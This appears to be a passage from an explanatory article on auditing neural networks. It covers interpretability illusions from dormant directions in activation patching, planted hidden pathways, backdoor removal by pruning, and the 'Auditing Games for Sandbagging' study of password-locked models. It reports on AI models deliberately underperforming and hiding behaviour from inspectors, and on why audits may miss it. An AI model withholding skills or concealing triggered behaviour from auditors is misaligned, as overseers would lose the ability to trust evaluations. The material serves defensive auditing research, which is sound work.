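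Feed-forward layers are especially prone to this problem because they have more neurons than output channels. Each one in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 channels, so activity along at least 2,304 directions has no effect on the layer's output. This is true even if every neuron is active, so a list of silent neurons would not reveal these directions.

The same mechanism may explain an earlier finding that factual edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. In such an edit, researchers change one layer's weights to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example. Makelov and colleagues show that these edits closely resemble patches through a dormant direction. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stores the fact.

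### The reply, and what remains of the point

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as discoveries about how networks spread information over many neurons.

They also argue that the test rejects sound directions. In the tiny network, the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ belongs to the neuron that produces all of the output, but this direction also has a part that the output weights cancel out. They calculate that removing that part leaves the patch with only 20% of its effect, so the output reaches 1.4 instead of 3. The same calculation gives 40% for the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)$, so the sound direction scores worse on the test.

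This result depends on the length of the remaining vector. The calculation leaves it shorter than 1, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. After rescaling, both directions keep their full effect and the output is 3 in each case. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling strengthens their objection, but direct calculation in this network gives the opposite result. Because the network has only one output, removing the ignored part turns both directions into multiples of $(0, 2, 1)$, so neither version of the test can tell the sound direction from the misleading one in a network this small.

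Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from real models weak. The patch in GPT-2's feed-forward layer changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as finding nothing. A large drop in preference can leave the answer unchanged. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure records a drop of about 50%, but the model still favours the right name. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a single component can matter without changing the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues object that each direction in the experiments on facts was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair.

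The two groups agree on the main measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, DAS changed 70% of answers when applied to the residual stream and 4% when applied to the feed-forward layer. The groups also do not dispute the arithmetic of the tiny network. A patch can produce the expected answer by a route that ordinary inputs never take, but it is not yet known how often this happens.

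*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their normal distribution. Some of these departures are harmless, but others activate hidden pathways. To tell the two apart, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed exactly which patches relied on them.

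When DAS searched a model with planted pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of its successful patches on a task of choosing between "he" and "she" got most of their effect from those pathways. On a task about matching verbs to nouns, where the models' own signal is stronger, the share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. A search for an effective direction can thus settle on a dormant pathway when that is easier than the model's own.

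Measuring how unusual the patched activation was did not reveal the problem. On the "he" or "she" task, patches that worked through a planted pathway were typically closer to normal activations than genuine patches were. Liu and Chen had more success when they forced each neuron in later layers to stay within the range it has on ordinary inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared.

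In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended on out-of-range activity by this test. The main exception was a version of DAS that could not use the most important directions. On the verb task, 49 of its 154 successful patches in Qwen2.5-7B depended on such activity. These are only suspected cases, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

The low rate is reassuring only about pathways that push single neurons outside their normal range. In models with planted pathways, the test caught 80–94% of the misleading patches that did this, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Dormant directions can therefore mislead inspectors, especially those who search for a direction by optimisation, but no good estimate exists of how often this happens in ordinary models.

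### Why concealed behaviour need not be in silent parts

The main argument against the worry that inactive components weaken oversight is that networks don't keep each behaviour in its own neurons. One neuron often plays several roles, an observation that Wu and colleagues trace to work from the 1980s. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks similarly represent features as overlapping directions. A neuron that helps with grammar in every sentence can also take part in a response to a rare trigger.

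An active neuron can also behave differently on rare inputs because its activation is much larger there. A neuron that computes $\max(0, x)$ outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the reference data in the first section, and 150 at $x = 150$. With the same outgoing weight of 4 as neuron D, it would add 600 to the output, three times as much as D, but an inventory of silent neurons would include D and omit this neuron.

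Removing components that are inactive on the test data proves little, because the test results stay the same whether or not those components encoded any behaviour. An auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't check whether the backdoor is gone. Any behaviour in the active components also remains.

Removing inactive components still deletes whatever they held, and in the Fine-Pruning experiments it greatly weakened backdoors whose makers had not expected it. A developer might reasonably use removal as a low-effort precaution, as long as nobody presents it as evidence that the model has no hidden behaviour.

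### Withheld skills

A model may also perform below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A hidden skill is a different problem from an inactive component (see the first section).

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. The other team had to find the two underperforming models. Using transcripts, varied prompts and classifiers trained on internal activations, it judged only one of the five models correctly. When it was also allowed to train the models, it judged two correctly.

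Training on a single correct answer was the most useful method. It restored one underperforming model to full performance, which revealed that the model had been underperforming. The other model underperformed only on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the team ran out of time to train it on those. Later analysis found that the training would have raised its score on them by 35 percentage points. However, the same training also raised a normal model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, which led the team to conclude wrongly that this model was underperforming. Retraining is therefore better at recovering a withheld skill than at proving that a model withheld one.

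Adding noise gave weaker results. Tice and colleagues reported in 2024 that random changes to the weights can improve a sandbagging model's score, perhaps by disrupting whatever holds the skill back. When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this after the contest, the best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where the models underperformed, and 1.04 times on tasks where they did not. The difference was too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model.

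Both underperforming models were based on Llama 3.3 70B, and the first team had trained them directly to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that skills locked by a password may be easier to recover than skills a model withholds for reasons of its own.

### What an audit can claim

An inventory of inactive components shows only that they stayed below a stated threshold on the stated data. A removal test can also show that the model's behaviour on those data does not depend on them. The model could still have hidden behaviour despite both results, though a long list of inactive components is not proof of it.

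For some neurons, the weights support a claim about every possible input. Many transformers rescale the vector that enters a feed-forward block to the fixed length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of channels. If a ReLU neuron has no bias, its contribution to the residual stream can then never be longer than

$$\sqrt{d}\,\|w_{\text{in}}\|\,\|w_{\text{out}}\|$$

where $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ are its incoming and outgoing weights, with any scale factors from the normalisation included in $w_{\text{in}}$. With 4,096 channels and weight vectors of length 0.01, the limit is 0.0064. If that is tiny compared with the residual stream, the neuron can do very little by itself, whatever the trigger. Weight decay may leave many silent neurons with weights this small. For weight vectors of length 1 the limit is 64, which rules out nothing.

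An auditor can also inspect the weights for signs of tampering. Zeng and colleagues report a detector that flagged 91.4% of altered models and 9.7% of unaltered ones. If one model in 1,000 on a public site had been altered, the detector would flag about 106 unaltered models for each altered one it caught, so a flag is only a reason to look further. The detector also looks for just one known kind of alteration, so a model that passes may contain another. Zeng and colleagues advise users to treat audits as "evidence, not guarantees".

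An audit report on inactive parts should include:

- the definition of "inactive", the threshold, the reference data, and the resulting bound on rare firings;
- any attempts to activate the silent parts with other inputs, and what happened when they fired;
- the effect of removing all the silent parts together, and the values that replaced their outputs;
- the largest contribution that each silent neuron could make, where its weights give a useful limit;
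- changes in the silent parts since the previous version or the original release;
- for any claim based on patching, whether a search chose the direction and whether the effect depends on a part that later weights ignore;
- how many deliberately planted test cases the same procedure found, and how many false alarms it raised;
- which active neurons, heads and directions the audit did not examine.
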